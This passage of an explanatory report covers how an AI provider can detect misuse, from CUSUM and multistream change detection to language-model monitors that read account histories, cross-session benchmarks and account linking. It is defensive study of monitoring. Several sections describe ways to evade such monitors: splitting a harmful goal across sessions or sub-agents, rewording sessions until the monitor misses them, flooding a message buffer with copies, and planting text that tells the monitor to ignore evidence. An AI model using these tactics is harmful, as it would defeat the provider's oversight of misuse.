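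The strength of the evidence can depend heavily on how the probability of a chance result is estimated. Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to the activity of 3,571 genes in two types of leukaemia and got a score of 6.1. In simulations that assumed bell-curve noise, the probability of getting such a score by chance was about 0.005%. When they shuffled the real measurements instead, it was about 1%, or 200 times as high.

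Correlation between accounts is harder to deal with. Hall and Jin, cited in Donoho and Jin's review, found that ordinary higher criticism could perform poorly under strong correlation. They then developed "innovated" higher criticism, which uses the correlations to transform the data and can detect fainter signals. To use it, the provider would have to know the correlations or estimate them accurately, and 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs. The known results also require most pairs to be almost uncorrelated. A swing that moves every account together breaks that condition, so the provider would have to remove its effect from the data first.

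The threshold is also hard to set from theory. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025) says that how higher criticism behaves when data are dependent or don't follow a bell curve is still largely an open question, and derives a large-sample distribution for some of these cases. A provider with a long enough record could instead set the threshold using data from past weeks, as Neill recommends for scan statistics.

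## Choosing the time window

Every test so far has used one week of counts, but a scheme can end within a day or run for months. The unit of aggregation therefore includes the length of the window as well as the set of accounts, and a poor choice of either can hide a scheme.

The example's 20 accounts together average 80 benign events a week, or about 11.4 a day. The table shows the signal strength of the scheme's 60 events, assuming the provider already knows which accounts' events to add up.

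| How long the scheme lasts | One-day window | One-week window | Ten-week window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day | 17.7 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| One week | 2.5 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Ten weeks | 0.25 | 0.67 | 2.1 |

A window that is too long dilutes the scheme's signal and one that is too short fragments it, as the overlap formula predicts. But the slow scheme is hard to detect even with the right window, because that window also includes ten weeks of benign events alongside the scheme's 60 events.

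The window also has to start at the right time. If the scheme's seven days straddle two calendar weeks, with 30 events in each, the organisation alert's chance of catching it falls from 35% to about 6%. A seven-day window that moves forward one day at a time avoids this. This requires seven times as many tests, though neighbouring windows share most of their data.

### Looking again every week

A weekly monitor has a new chance of a false alarm every week. If that chance is 5%, the provider should expect about 2.6 false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5%, the provider would have to raise the organisation threshold from 468 events to 489, which would reduce the chance of catching the one-week scheme from 35% to about 8%.

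Any fixed threshold will eventually produce a false alarm, so the theory of continuous monitoring measures errors in units of time. The average run length is the expected time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. For a monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm each week, it is 1/0.05 = 20 weeks, though a false alarm is more likely than not within the first 14 weeks.

The detection delay is the expected time from the start of a scheme to the alert. *Optimal Sequential Detection by Sparsity Likelihood* (2023) gives the standard definition, which uses the least favourable start date:

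D(T) = sup over ν ≥ 1 of E_ν(T − ν + 1 | T ≥ ν)

Here T is the period in which the alert fires and ν is the period in which the scheme starts, so an alert in the scheme's first week counts as a delay of 1. A fair comparison between monitors holds the average run length fixed and compares delays.

### CUSUM

A provider can look for a lasting increase without choosing a window length. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running score for each unit:

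S_n = max(0, S_(n−1) + X_n − μ − k), with S_0 = 0

X_n is the count in week n, μ is the benign average, and k is an allowance, usually half the increase that the provider wants to detect. Suppose the provider wants to detect a scheme that adds 40 events a week to an organisation's average of 400. Each week it adds the count to the score, subtracts 420 (the average plus an allowance of 20), and replaces any negative result with zero. An alert fires when the score reaches 65. In this invented example, the scheme starts in week 4.

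| Week | Count | Count minus 420 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 395 | −25 | 0 |
| 2 | 431 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 402 | −18 | 0 |
| 4 | 446 | 26 | 26 |
| 5 | 428 | 8 | 34 |
| 6 | 449 | 29 | 63 |
| 7 | 437 | 17 | 80 (alert) |

None of these counts reaches the weekly alert's threshold of 468. The score was last at zero in week 3, which correctly suggests that the scheme began in week 4.

Resetting the score to zero whenever it would turn negative lets a CUSUM handle an unknown start date. Otherwise, a quiet year would leave a large negative balance for a new scheme to cancel before the score could rise above zero. With the reset, the score equals the highest total of "count minus 420" over all windows ending in the current week, or zero if every total is negative. A CUSUM therefore scans every possible start date, although the provider stores only one number per organisation.

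The allowance also has a basis in likelihood. If a scheme raises the average from 400 to 440, a count of x has an evidence score of x·ln(1.1) − 40, or about 0.095(x − 420). Summing these scores is almost the same as summing x − 420, apart from the constant factor of 0.095.

With a threshold of 65, the CUSUM would produce a false alarm about once every 24 weeks across all 100 organisations, slightly less often than the weekly alert. It would take about four weeks on average to catch the scheme that adds 40 events a week. The weekly alert would take about 12 weeks, because it has only an 8.6% chance of catching the scheme each week.

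The CUSUM does worse on short schemes. It would catch the running example's single burst of 60 events only about one time in six, compared with 35% for the weekly alert. It also accumulates any error in the expected count. If an organisation's benign average were really 420, the score would not tend to fall back, and that organisation alone would cause a false alarm about every 19 weeks, rather than about every 90 weeks with the weekly alert.

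### Several windows at once

A provider that wants to catch both bursts and slow schemes can run several windows together. Suppose it tests each organisation every week over the past one, two, four and eight weeks, and gives each window a quarter of the permitted error. The one-week threshold rises from 468 to 476, which lowers the chance of catching the burst of 60 from 35% to about 22%. But if a scheme adds 40 events a week, the four-week window has about a 61% chance of raising an alert after four weeks, and the eight-week window has about a 97% chance after eight.

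Chan (2015), *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data*, uses every window length up to some limit and then lengths that grow by a fixed ratio, much like the ladder of group sizes described earlier. Its proof also shows how to set a threshold that is safe for any choice of lengths. The average run length is at least γ periods if the chance of a false alarm in the first 2γ periods is at most a half. At most 2γ² + γ windows start and end in that time. If the score is a log-likelihood ratio, it reaches b or more in any one window of benign data with probability at most e^(−b). The chance of a false alarm in those 2γ periods is therefore at most (2γ² + γ)e^(−b), which equals a half when the threshold is b = ln(4γ² + 2γ).

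For γ = 5,000 this gives b = 18.4, but the bound is very conservative. In Chan's simulations with 100 data streams, a threshold of about 4.3 was enough for one version of his score, so a provider would do better to find the threshold by simulation.

### When an unknown few of many streams change

The provider may not know which accounts a continuing scheme uses, or when it started. Statisticians treat each account's counts as a data stream and study how quickly a monitor can detect a change in a few streams without knowing in advance which ones. The simplest method is to run a CUSUM on each stream and raise an alarm when the largest crosses a threshold. According to *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (2023), this method performs poorly when many streams change.

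*Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams* (Mei, 2010) adds up the CUSUM scores of all the streams. This needs little computing, and each stream can have its own start date. When only a few streams change, however, random variation in the other streams' scores hides the change.

Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, reduce the influence of streams that look normal. For each possible start date, they calculate how many standard deviations each stream's total since then is above average. A stream that is U standard deviations above average contributes

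ln(1 − p₀ + p₀ · e^(U²/2))

where p₀ is a guess at the share of streams that changed. (Streams below average count as U = 0.) The monitor adds up the contributions and keeps the highest sum over all start dates. With p₀ = 0.1, a stream 1 standard deviation above average contributes only 0.06, while a stream 3 standard deviations above average contributes 2.3.

Chan replaces e^(U²/2) with a multiple of e^(U²/4), which grows more slowly. He chose this form to match the faintest excess of high values that any test could detect among many streams. This is the same limit as the detection boundary for scattered schemes.

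The table shows average delays in simulations with 100 independent streams, where the change raises every observation in an affected stream by 1 standard deviation. The average run length is about 5,000 observations for every method. Chan took the first three rows from Xie and Siegmund and added his own.

| Method | 1 stream changes | 3 | 10 | 30 | All 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest score | 25.5 | 18.1 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
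| Mei's sum | 53.2 | 23.0 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Xie and Siegmund (p₀ = 0.1) | 31.6 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Chan (p₀ = 0.1) | 26.8 | 13.4 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

Of the four methods, the largest score works best when only one stream changes, but worst once ten do. Chan also simulated 10,000 streams, the same as the number of accounts on the example platform. When one stream changed, Mei's sum took 246.5 observations to detect the change, the largest score took 32.7 and Chan's method took 37.7. When 100 streams changed, Mei's sum took 12.0, the largest score 13.9 and Chan's method 4.5.

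Mei proves that the sum minimises delay for every possible combination of changed streams, but only in the limit as false alarms become extremely rare. The 246.5 figure shows that this result may be a poor guide to delay on a platform with thousands of accounts and a realistic false alarm rate.

### How delay depends on the share affected

When very few streams change, the delay is roughly 2 ln γ/(μ²m), where m is the number of affected streams and μ is the increase in each, in standard deviations. This is because each affected stream adds μ²/2 of evidence per observation on average, and the total must reach about ln γ. Doubling the number of affected streams therefore halves the delay. If the monitor must also find a single affected stream among N, it needs about ln N more evidence. For one affected stream with μ = 1 and γ = 5,000, the predicted delay is 26 observations when N is 100 and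 35 when N is 10,000, close to the simulated 25.5 and 32.7 for the largest score.

Chan proves that the halving rule stops applying once m exceeds about ln γ, which is 8.5 here. Beyond that point, the delay grows in proportion to ln N, with a factor that comes from the detection boundary. When enough streams change, the best methods detect the change at the first observation.

These results suggest that the scheme scattered over 20 organisations is easier to detect over several weeks. No test can catch it more than about 13% of the time from one week's counts. If it adds three events to each of the same 20 accounts every week, the shift in each account's running total grows from 1.5 standard deviations after one week to 3 after four weeks. Chan's detection delays for 10 and 100 streams, adjusted for the larger shift, suggest that his method would take four or five weeks to detect the scheme.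 That estimate assumes that the counts follow a bell curve and the accounts are independent, and it does not hold if the scheme moves to new accounts.

The provider also has to guess the share p₀. Xie and Siegmund suggest running two versions of their method side by side, one with a small p₀ and one with a large one. In simulations with 400 streams, they compared a pair using 0.02 and 0.33 with a single version using 0.1. The pair cut the delay from 27.1 to 22.9 observations when two streams changed by 1 standard deviation. It did just as well as the single version when 40 streams changed by 0.7 standard deviations, a case that suited the single version.

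Accounts in a scheme may also start at different times. Chan simulated staggered starts with 100 streams, with one more stream changing at each observation. Mei's sum, which doesn't assume a common start, took 11.9 observations to detect shifts of 1 standard deviation, while Chan's method took 10.4 to 10.9. Mei's sum matched or beat Chan's method only when the shifts were smaller.

### Eight years of password guessing

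Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, used a CUSUM to find password-guessing attacks spread over many computers. The attacks targeted SSH, a standard way to log in to a remote machine. The study covers logins from January 2005 to December 2012 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US research centre with about 4,000 employees and visitors.

The detector counts failed logins in every 100 attempts across the whole site. Counting by attempts instead of by hour makes quiet and busy periods comparable and lets the detector react faster when an attack is heavy. An AI provider could similarly count flagged events per 1,000 requests, and this rate would stay the same if flagged events and requests rose in proportion.

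Legitimate users failed 7 times per 100 attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 4.24. If every attempt had failed independently with the same probability, the standard deviation would have been about 2.6. Javed and Paxson therefore fitted a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the failure probability vary between blocks of 100. They set the CUSUM to detect 10 extra failures per block and calculated the effects of different thresholds. The table converts their results from blocks to time, using the site's average of about five blocks a day.

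| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 29 days | 0.6 days |
| 20 | 2 years | 1 day |
| 30 | 55 years | 1.4 days |
| 40 | 1,400 years | 1.8 days |

Waiting an extra 0.4 days makes false alarms about 26 times rarer. The researchers chose a threshold of 20. They expected 16 false alarms in eight years, although a rate of one every two years would produce only about four. When they removed the likely attacks from the data and ran a test, they got 12 false alarms. The calculation treats blocks as independent, so runs of failures by the same user could explain some of the excess.

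An alert shows only that the site's failure rate has risen, so the second stage works out which computers took part. It estimates when the attack began by subtracting the expected delay from the time of the alert. It then removes the computer with the most failures and checks whether the CUSUM still raises an alert. About three-quarters of the alerts disappeared at this step, which meant that a single source had caused them. For the rest, the researchers set aside users who had previously logged in successfully from the same computer, then searched, partly by hand, for computers that had tried the same servers or usernames.

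The system flagged 99 periods of distributed attack, nine of which were false alarms. The researchers grouped the other 90 into 35 campaigns involving 9,306 attacking computers. They also found that the system had wrongly labelled 37 harmless computers as attackers. Two campaigns broke into accounts, and the laboratory apparently never noticed one of the two.

Per-host detection, in which each server counts the failures from each remote computer, would have missed all 35 campaigns. This doesn't measure how often per-host detection fails, because the researchers had already removed the 7,476 computers that it would easily have caught. The study also doesn't show how many campaigns its own detector missed, since nobody has a complete list of the attacks.

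A simpler detector that added up each remote computer's activity across all the laboratory's servers could have found a large fraction of the campaigns. But Javed and Paxson identify three that neither kind of per-source count would have caught. In one, 1,734 computers tried passwords on five servers over about a month in 2009, averaging fewer than six attempts an hour per computer while active.

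## From single steps to one account's whole history: tests on AI monitors

Most of the methods described so far count flagged events, so they miss a scheme whose steps each look harmless on their own. A language model can read the steps together, and several experiments from 2025 and 2026 varied how much of one user's activity the model read, from a single action to dozens of sessions.

### From single actions to whole sessions

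In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave nine AI models control of a computer in a sealed test environment and told them to carry out 52 harmful tasks. A separate model, the monitor, judged each action in turn, and a task counted as detected if the monitor flagged any action. On average, the four monitors they tried detected 77% of the tasks.

The researchers then had two of the monitors summarise one agent's actions and judge the summaries. These monitors had detected 76.9% and 75.0% of that agent's tasks when judging actions one at a time. Summaries raised detection by up to 13%, and the stronger monitor improved more. Its detection rate would therefore rise to about 87%, or to 90% if the 13% means percentage points.

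A single action is often ambiguous. Copying photos to another folder could be a backup or the start of a theft. When the monitors read only the actions, without the task instruction or the agent's reasoning, detection fell to 62.1% and 55.2% (excluding tasks the agent refused at once). The instructions often stated the harmful aim openly, though someone who splits up a task to avoid detection would leave it out.

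The study also reports no false alarm rate, because it scored the monitors only on malicious tasks. Since one flagged action is enough to flag a whole task, a monitor that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless actions would flag about 18% of harmless tasks with ten actions.

Tian and colleagues took the summary method from Anthropic. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain that a request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Only the overall pattern distinguishes them. In the first stage of their method, a model summarizes each interaction, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) to a few hundred. In the second, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and reports on the pattern. It cites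 typical interactions so that a human reviewer can check them.

Anthropic staff judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. These ratings don't measure the risk that the first stage, which summarises each interaction separately, drops a detail that matters only in combination with another session. The second stage is harder to check because its reports contain broader inferences.

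### The case for a cumulative view

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured false alarms. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests that each look innocent. The table gives results for these attacks, with each monitor allowed to flag at most 10% of benign transcripts. The last column shows how often the first flag came after the agent had committed to something harmful but before it completed the goal.

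| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Attacks detected | First flag at the right time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Whole conversation so far | The agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Whole conversation so far | The aim of all the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Passages that an earlier model call picked out | Those passages | 93.2% | 49.5% |

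The first two monitors both judge the agent's actions but differ in how much they read, so the gain of 16 percentage points is good evidence that history helps. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag may be useful if it only prompts human review, but it's a serious problem if it stops the agent.

A false alarm rate of 10% would also be far too high for routine use. If each of the example platform's 10,000 accounts has ten sessions a week, the provider would get about 10,000 false alarms a week. If one flagged session were enough to send an account to review, and errors were independent, 65% of innocent accounts would be sent to review every week.

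The argument for reading more also applies across conversations. Pramod and colleagues consider an agent that passes each part of a harmful task to a different sub-agent. A monitor that reads each sub-agent's transcript separately then has the same problem as one that reads single messages. They suggest monitoring the coordinating agent, whose transcript contains every request. If a person instead opens a new session for each part, no single transcript contains every request, and the provider has to assemble one from the account's history.

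Rereading that history would take a lot of compute. In a conversation of 72 messages, a monitor that rereads everything after each message reads 2,628 messages instead of 72. For an account with years of sessions, a monitor has to work from summaries, a selection of messages, or some other compact record.

### An inventory of what each user has obtained

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested a compact record of this kind. They first checked whether separate sessions help an attacker. They divided two harmful projects, one involving online fraud and one involving a simple weapon, into steps and tried them on nine AI models. An attempt counted as successful if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when a single request contained all the steps, 26% when the steps came one after another in one conversation, and 37.4% when each step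 had its own session. For some models, splitting up the task made little difference.

They then compared three monitors on 336 user histories. The first judged each session alone. The second kept the 20 messages across all sessions that most resembled descriptions of known attacks, and judged those together. The third, called Magnet, keeps an inventory of the components that each user has obtained:

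1. Experts list the attacks they are worried about and break each one into components.
2. After each session, a language model reads the AI's answers, but not the user's requests, and marks each component as present or absent.
3. The monitor adds any new components to the user's inventory. Repeats change nothing, and no component ever leaves.
4. It flags the user when the inventory contains a set share of the components of any one attack.

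In this invented example, an attack has five components, A to E, and the monitor flags a user who has four of them.

| Session | Components found | Inventory afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | None | A |
| 3 | C, D | A, C, D |
| 4 | C | A, C, D |
| 5 | E | A, C, D, E (alert) |

The monitor ignores requests because users can easily disguise their intentions, for example by claiming to be students. What the AI has produced is harder to disguise.

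In the table below, precision (P) is the share of flagged histories that were attacks, and recall (R) is the share of attacks that the monitor flagged. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). The published percentages fit a test with 168 attacks and 168 other histories, and the counts and the inventory's precision are calculated on that basis.

| Monitor | Attacks found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
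| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each session alone | 75 | 3 | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 7 | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Inventory | 126 | 6 | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Reading across sessions clearly helped, since each method found at least 46 more attacks than judging each session alone. The inventory found five more attacks than the message selection and raised one fewer false alarm, differences too small to show which method is better.

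The high precision also depends on half the histories being attacks, which is why Pramod and colleagues avoid F1. If ten of the example platform's 10,000 accounts belonged to attackers, then at the rates in the table the inventory would flag seven or eight of them and about 360 innocent accounts, a precision of about 2%. This estimate is rough because the false-alarm rate is based on only six false alarms, and some of the 168 non-attack histories were failed attacks, not ordinary use.

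### Do harmless sessions weaken the message selection?

Isak and Dressman added more and more benign sessions to the attack histories and found that the monitors' F1 scores stayed fairly stable. This result doesn't support the argument in their introduction that benign sessions weaken the message-selection method by diluting the attack. The stable scores make sense for a method that ranks messages by their resemblance to known attacks, because no number of unrelated messages will displace a suspicious one.

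An attacker could instead try to fill the 20 places with copies of one suspicious session. With no copying, the message selection caught 59% of a sample of 100 attacks. It caught 71% when one session appeared 15 times, but only 44% when it appeared 20 times and 43% when it appeared 25 times. The inventory's recall varied between 62% and 73%, though duplicates should not affect it. Since recall can vary that much for other reasons, the smaller changes probably mean little, but the fall at 20 and 25 copies is fairly convincing evidence that copying can defeat the message selection.

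### When the full record hides the attack

The message selection is based on *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), which compared three monitors on a benchmark called CSTM-Bench. The benchmark has 26 attacks spread over many sessions, 14 ordinary benign histories, and 14 benign histories that resemble attacks, such as a long run of routine approvals. In a second version, another AI model reworded the suspicious sessions to look like authorised work, with up to six attempts per session to get past the monitor that judges sessions separately.

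All three monitors used the same model. One judged each session alone, one read the full record, and one read a 50-entry buffer of the messages that stood out most.

| Monitor | Original attacks found (of 26) | Reworded attacks found (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary histories (of 14) | False alarms, attack-like histories (of 14) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each session alone | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
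| Full record | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Buffer | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

Judging sessions separately caught every original attack in CSTM-Bench but fewer than half of the attacks in the Magnet test. One reason is that each original CSTM-Bench attack had at least one session that looked bad by itself. The CSTM-Bench monitor also raised alerts much more readily, with false alarms on 12 of the 28 benign histories. Those histories had about 17 sessions each, so a false-alarm rate of roughly 3% per session would be enough to cause that many.

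With the full record, the monitor caught five of the 12 reworded attacks that the session-by-session monitor missed. But the full record also caused it to miss six attacks in which at least one session still looked suspicious by itself. Azarafrooz attributes these misses to dilution, because a few odd sessions were surrounded by many that looked like authorised work. Even the longest record filled only 15% of what the model could read at once, so it had not run out of space.

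A stricter standard for raising alerts could also explain the misses, as the full-record monitor had fewer false alarms than the one that judged sessions separately. It doesn't so easily explain why the monitor with the buffer found more attacks than the full-record monitor and raised fewer false alarms. Dilution is a plausible explanation, but the buffer's success is weaker evidence for it than it first appears, because the attack histories had only 22 to 40 messages each. A buffer with 50 places could hold them all if each message took one place. The way the buffer merges and orders its entries, or the different instructions its monitor received, may have helped as much as leaving things out.

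The numbers are also small. Azarafrooz warns that the uncertainty ranges for the monitors overlap, that all the models came from one company, and that nobody had tuned the instructions.

Joining sessions creates another weakness, because the user wrote much of the text that the monitor reads. Fragments that look harmless in separate sessions can combine into an instruction for the monitor to ignore the evidence. An attacker can also add a final session claiming that everything before it was an authorised exercise. If a monitor drops the case because of this claim, CSTM-Bench counts it as a miss.

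### Inventories that never forget

An inventory avoids the dilution that affects a reader of the full record, because harmless sessions can't remove anything from it. But many of the components it lists have innocent uses, and a user who stays long enough may collect them all by chance.

Suppose an attack has c components, each of which appears innocently in a fraction f of sessions, independently of the others. The chance that an innocent user has all of them after n sessions is

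P = (1 − (1 − f)^n)^c

Here (1 − f)^n is the chance that a given component has never appeared. The table uses five components, each appearing in 1% of sessions.

| Sessions | Chance of having a given component | Chance of having all five | Chance of having at least three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.0008% | 0.75% |
| 30 | 26% | 0.12% | 11% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 74% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 99.9% |
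| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.98% | nearly 100% |

While n is small, P is roughly (nf)^c, so doubling the number of sessions multiplies the false alarms by up to 32. On the example platform, where each account has ten sessions a week, almost no accounts would have a full inventory after one week, about 1,000 of the 10,000 would after ten weeks, and nearly all would after two years.

Monitoring more kinds of attack makes this worse. If the experts listed 50 attacks with no components in common, over 99% of innocent users would complete at least one list within 100 sessions.

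The same thing happens if the provider keeps one inventory for a larger unit. An organisation with 100 accounts has 1,000 sessions a week, so nearly every innocent organisation of that size would have a full inventory after a week. A monitor that counts flagged events can raise its threshold for a large group, but an inventory that already requires all five components can't be made stricter in the same way. When evidence appears only in combination, monitoring too large a unit therefore causes false alarms instead of diluting the signal.

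The calculation assumes that all users are alike, which makes short histories look safer than they are. Suppose one user in ten is a web developer whose sessions each have a 10% chance of containing any given component, and the other nine never produce any. Each component still appears in 1% of sessions on average. But after only ten sessions, about 12% of the developers, or 1.2% of all users, would have all five components, which is roughly 1,500 times the figure in the table.

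The Magnet dilution test added benign sessions to histories that already contained an attack, so it doesn't address this problem. A test of false alarms would have to follow innocent users over hundreds of sessions and record how many of their inventories filled up.

### Making an inventory last longer

One remedy is to limit the inventory to recent sessions. If it covered only the last 30, about 0.12% of innocent users, or 12 accounts on the example platform, would have all five components at any one time. But 30 sessions is only three weeks of activity there, so an attacker who took longer to collect the components would escape detection.

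Experts could also define the components more narrowly. If each appeared innocently in 0.1% of sessions instead of 1%, the monitor could run for ten times as many sessions with about the same false alarm rate. Requiring more components also reduces false alarms. With ten components at the original 1%, only about 1% of innocent users would have them all after 100 sessions, compared with 10% for five. However, the monitor is then more likely to miss at least one. If it detects each component 90% of the time, it will find all five of an attacker's components 59% of the time, but all ten only 35% of the time. Flagging users who have most of the components instead of all of them would catch more attackers, but it would also increase false alarms.

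A provider could also treat a full inventory as a reason to read further rather than as proof of harmful activity. After 100 sessions per account, the example platform would have a million sessions on record, and about 1,000 innocent accounts would have full inventories. At most five sessions from each of these accounts would show where the components came from. A second monitor could read those sessions, at most 5,000 in total, and check whether the components fit together, for instance whether they concern the same target. A developer's unrelated projects would often fail that check.

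Isak and Dressman acknowledge that an inventory can detect only attacks that experts have already broken into components. Summaries are less restricted. Sumers and colleagues prompted their summariser to flag clearly harmful use even if it wasn't on their list, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the prompt didn't specifically cover.

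## Grouping accounts when identities cannot be trusted

A monitor that reads one account's whole history will still miss a person who uses a separate account for each part of a scheme. The provider first has to work out which accounts belong together. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "Sybil accounts" for fake identities that unfairly increase the power or resources of a single malicious user.

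A single Sybil account can look ordinary, with a real-sounding name and a believable profile. *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks* therefore describes a classifier that evaluates whole clusters of accounts. A provider can form these clusters by grouping accounts that share identifiers or behave similarly.

| Link | Accounts it joins | What avoiding it takes | Whom it joins wrongly |
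| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment method | Those that one card or bank account pays for | A new card for each account, or free accounts | Families, colleagues, a reseller's customers |
| Device | Those that log in from one browser or machine | Separate machines, or software that imitates them | People who share a computer |
| Network address | Those that connect through one address | Rented proxies or hijacked machines | Customers of one mobile network or office |
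| Organisation | Those under one contract | A second contract | Colleagues with no part in the scheme |
| Behaviour | Those that act at the same times, on the same targets or in similar words | More time, more targets, or a different style for each account | People who do the same job |

### Addresses that thousands of people share

Network addresses are easy to record, but many internet providers have too few and put large numbers of customers behind each one. Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, identified these addresses by their traffic, which follows a smooth daily curve rather than the irregular bursts of a single household. In July 2025, less than 2% of the active IPv4 addresses (the older and scarcer kind) on a large content network produced over 40% of the traffic, a share that had been rising since the start of 2024.

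Suppose all 20 of the scheme's accounts in the running example connect through one such address, along with 300 innocent accounts. The overlap formula gives this group a signal strength of 1.7, a quarter of the best attainable and well below the organisation's 3.0.

Acting against a shared address also harms innocent people. Giotsas and Fayed's *One IP address, many users* uses Cloudflare traffic to study addresses that internet carriers share among customers. Websites limited request rates for these addresses three times as often as for others, even though bots made up a smaller share of their requests on average (7% against 13.1%). The burden falls mainly on developing regions, which have the fewest addresses per user.

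### Linking accounts by their text

Language models can link accounts that share no identifier at all. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched online profiles that belonged to the same person:

1. A language model summarises what each person's posts reveal, such as their interests, writing style and incidental personal details.
2. The system turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and finds the nearest candidates.
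3. A model compares the best candidates and picks the most likely match.
4. The system gives the match a confidence score, and makes no guess if the score is too low.

At 99% precision, the method found 45.1% of the matches between LinkedIn profiles and accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. It found only 2.8% in a harder test on Reddit users who posted in different film communities. Lermen and colleagues warn that people who had openly linked their profiles are probably easier to match than those who want to stay anonymous, even after the researchers removed the direct links.

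The 99% precision also depends on every person in the test having a match. At 45.1% recall and 99% precision, the system wrongly links about 0.46% of the people it checks. If only 20 of the example platform's 10,000 accounts had a match, and the others were wrongly linked at the same rate, the provider would get about nine correct links and 46 wrong ones.

Lermen and colleagues present their system as evidence of a threat to privacy, and a provider that used a similar system would create the same threat. The provider could link an innocent person's work account to the account they use to ask about an illness. A payment card can also link the two accounts, but linking them that way does not require a model to profile what the person writes.

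### Wrong merges and wrong splits

Clustering dilutes the signal when it groups innocent accounts with a scheme's accounts, and fragments the signal when it splits the scheme's accounts across clusters. The table shows both errors in the running example, assuming that the provider sorts all 10,000 accounts into equal-sized clusters without looking at their flag counts, and allows a false alarm in at most one week in twenty.

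| Where the scheme's 20 accounts end up | Overlap | Signal strength per cluster | Chance of catching the scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cluster with nobody else | 1 | 6.7 | over 99% |
| One cluster with 20 innocent accounts | 0.71 | 4.7 | 84% |
| Two clusters of 10 with nobody else | 0.71 | 4.7 | 87% |
| One cluster with 80 innocent accounts | 0.45 | 3.0 | 35% |
| Five clusters of 4 with nobody else | 0.45 | 3.0 | 17% |
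| Two clusters, each with 10 scheme accounts and 30 innocent ones | 0.35 | 2.4 | 16% |

The chance of detection in the first row is higher than the 94% for the true group in a list of 50,000 candidates, because sorting the platform into clusters of 20 requires only 500 tests. Moderate errors of either kind still leave a good chance of detection.

The last row combines both errors. Each cluster has 160 benign events on average and 30 from the scheme, and the alert threshold is 208. A given cluster reaches that threshold only about 8.5% of the time. The provider would do better to ignore these links and test organisations instead.

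Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes the 30 innocent accounts are typical users. Clustering by behaviour tends to group people who do similar work. If the 30 accounts belonged to penetration testers who averaged 16 flagged events a week instead of 4, the signal strength would fall from 2.4 to 1.3.

### When links form chains

Many systems put two accounts in the same cluster if any chain of links connects them, so a cluster can stay whole even when some links are missed. The scheme's 20 accounts form 190 pairs. If the provider had an independent 45% chance of linking each pair, all 20 accounts would almost certainly end up in one cluster. If the chance were only 2.8%, about 12 accounts would have no links, and most of the rest would be in clusters of two or three.

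Chains are much less tolerant of wrong links. The next table assumes that the provider has found all the true links and that wrong links appear at random among the platform's 50 million pairs of accounts.

| Chance of a wrong link between two accounts | Average wrong links per account | Innocent accounts in the scheme's cluster | Signal strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | about 2 | 6.4 |
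| 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | about 20 | 4.7 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2 | about 8,000 | 0.3 |

Once accounts average more than one wrong link each, chains of links join a large part of the platform into a single cluster, and the provider is again monitoring something close to the platform total. On a platform with ten times as many accounts, this would happen at a tenth of the error rate. A provider can require stronger evidence for each link, but this risks splitting the scheme's accounts across clusters.

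### SynchroTrap at Facebook

The largest field study of this approach, *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014), is more than a decade old. It describes SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook used on its own site and on Instagram to look for accounts that repeatedly did the same thing at about the same time.

In one case, 450 accounts uploaded spam photos advertising diet pills. Over a week, they switched among a small set of network addresses, while 450 ordinary accounts uploaded photos at scattered times from many addresses. Cao and colleagues suggest that attackers act together to save money. The attackers control many accounts from a limited number of machines, and their customers often want a certain number of followers or likes by a deadline.

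SynchroTrap worked in five steps:

1. It recorded each action as a user, a time and an object, such as the page that the user liked or the address they logged in from.
2. It counted two users' actions as a match if they involved the same object and happened within a set time of each other, for example an hour.
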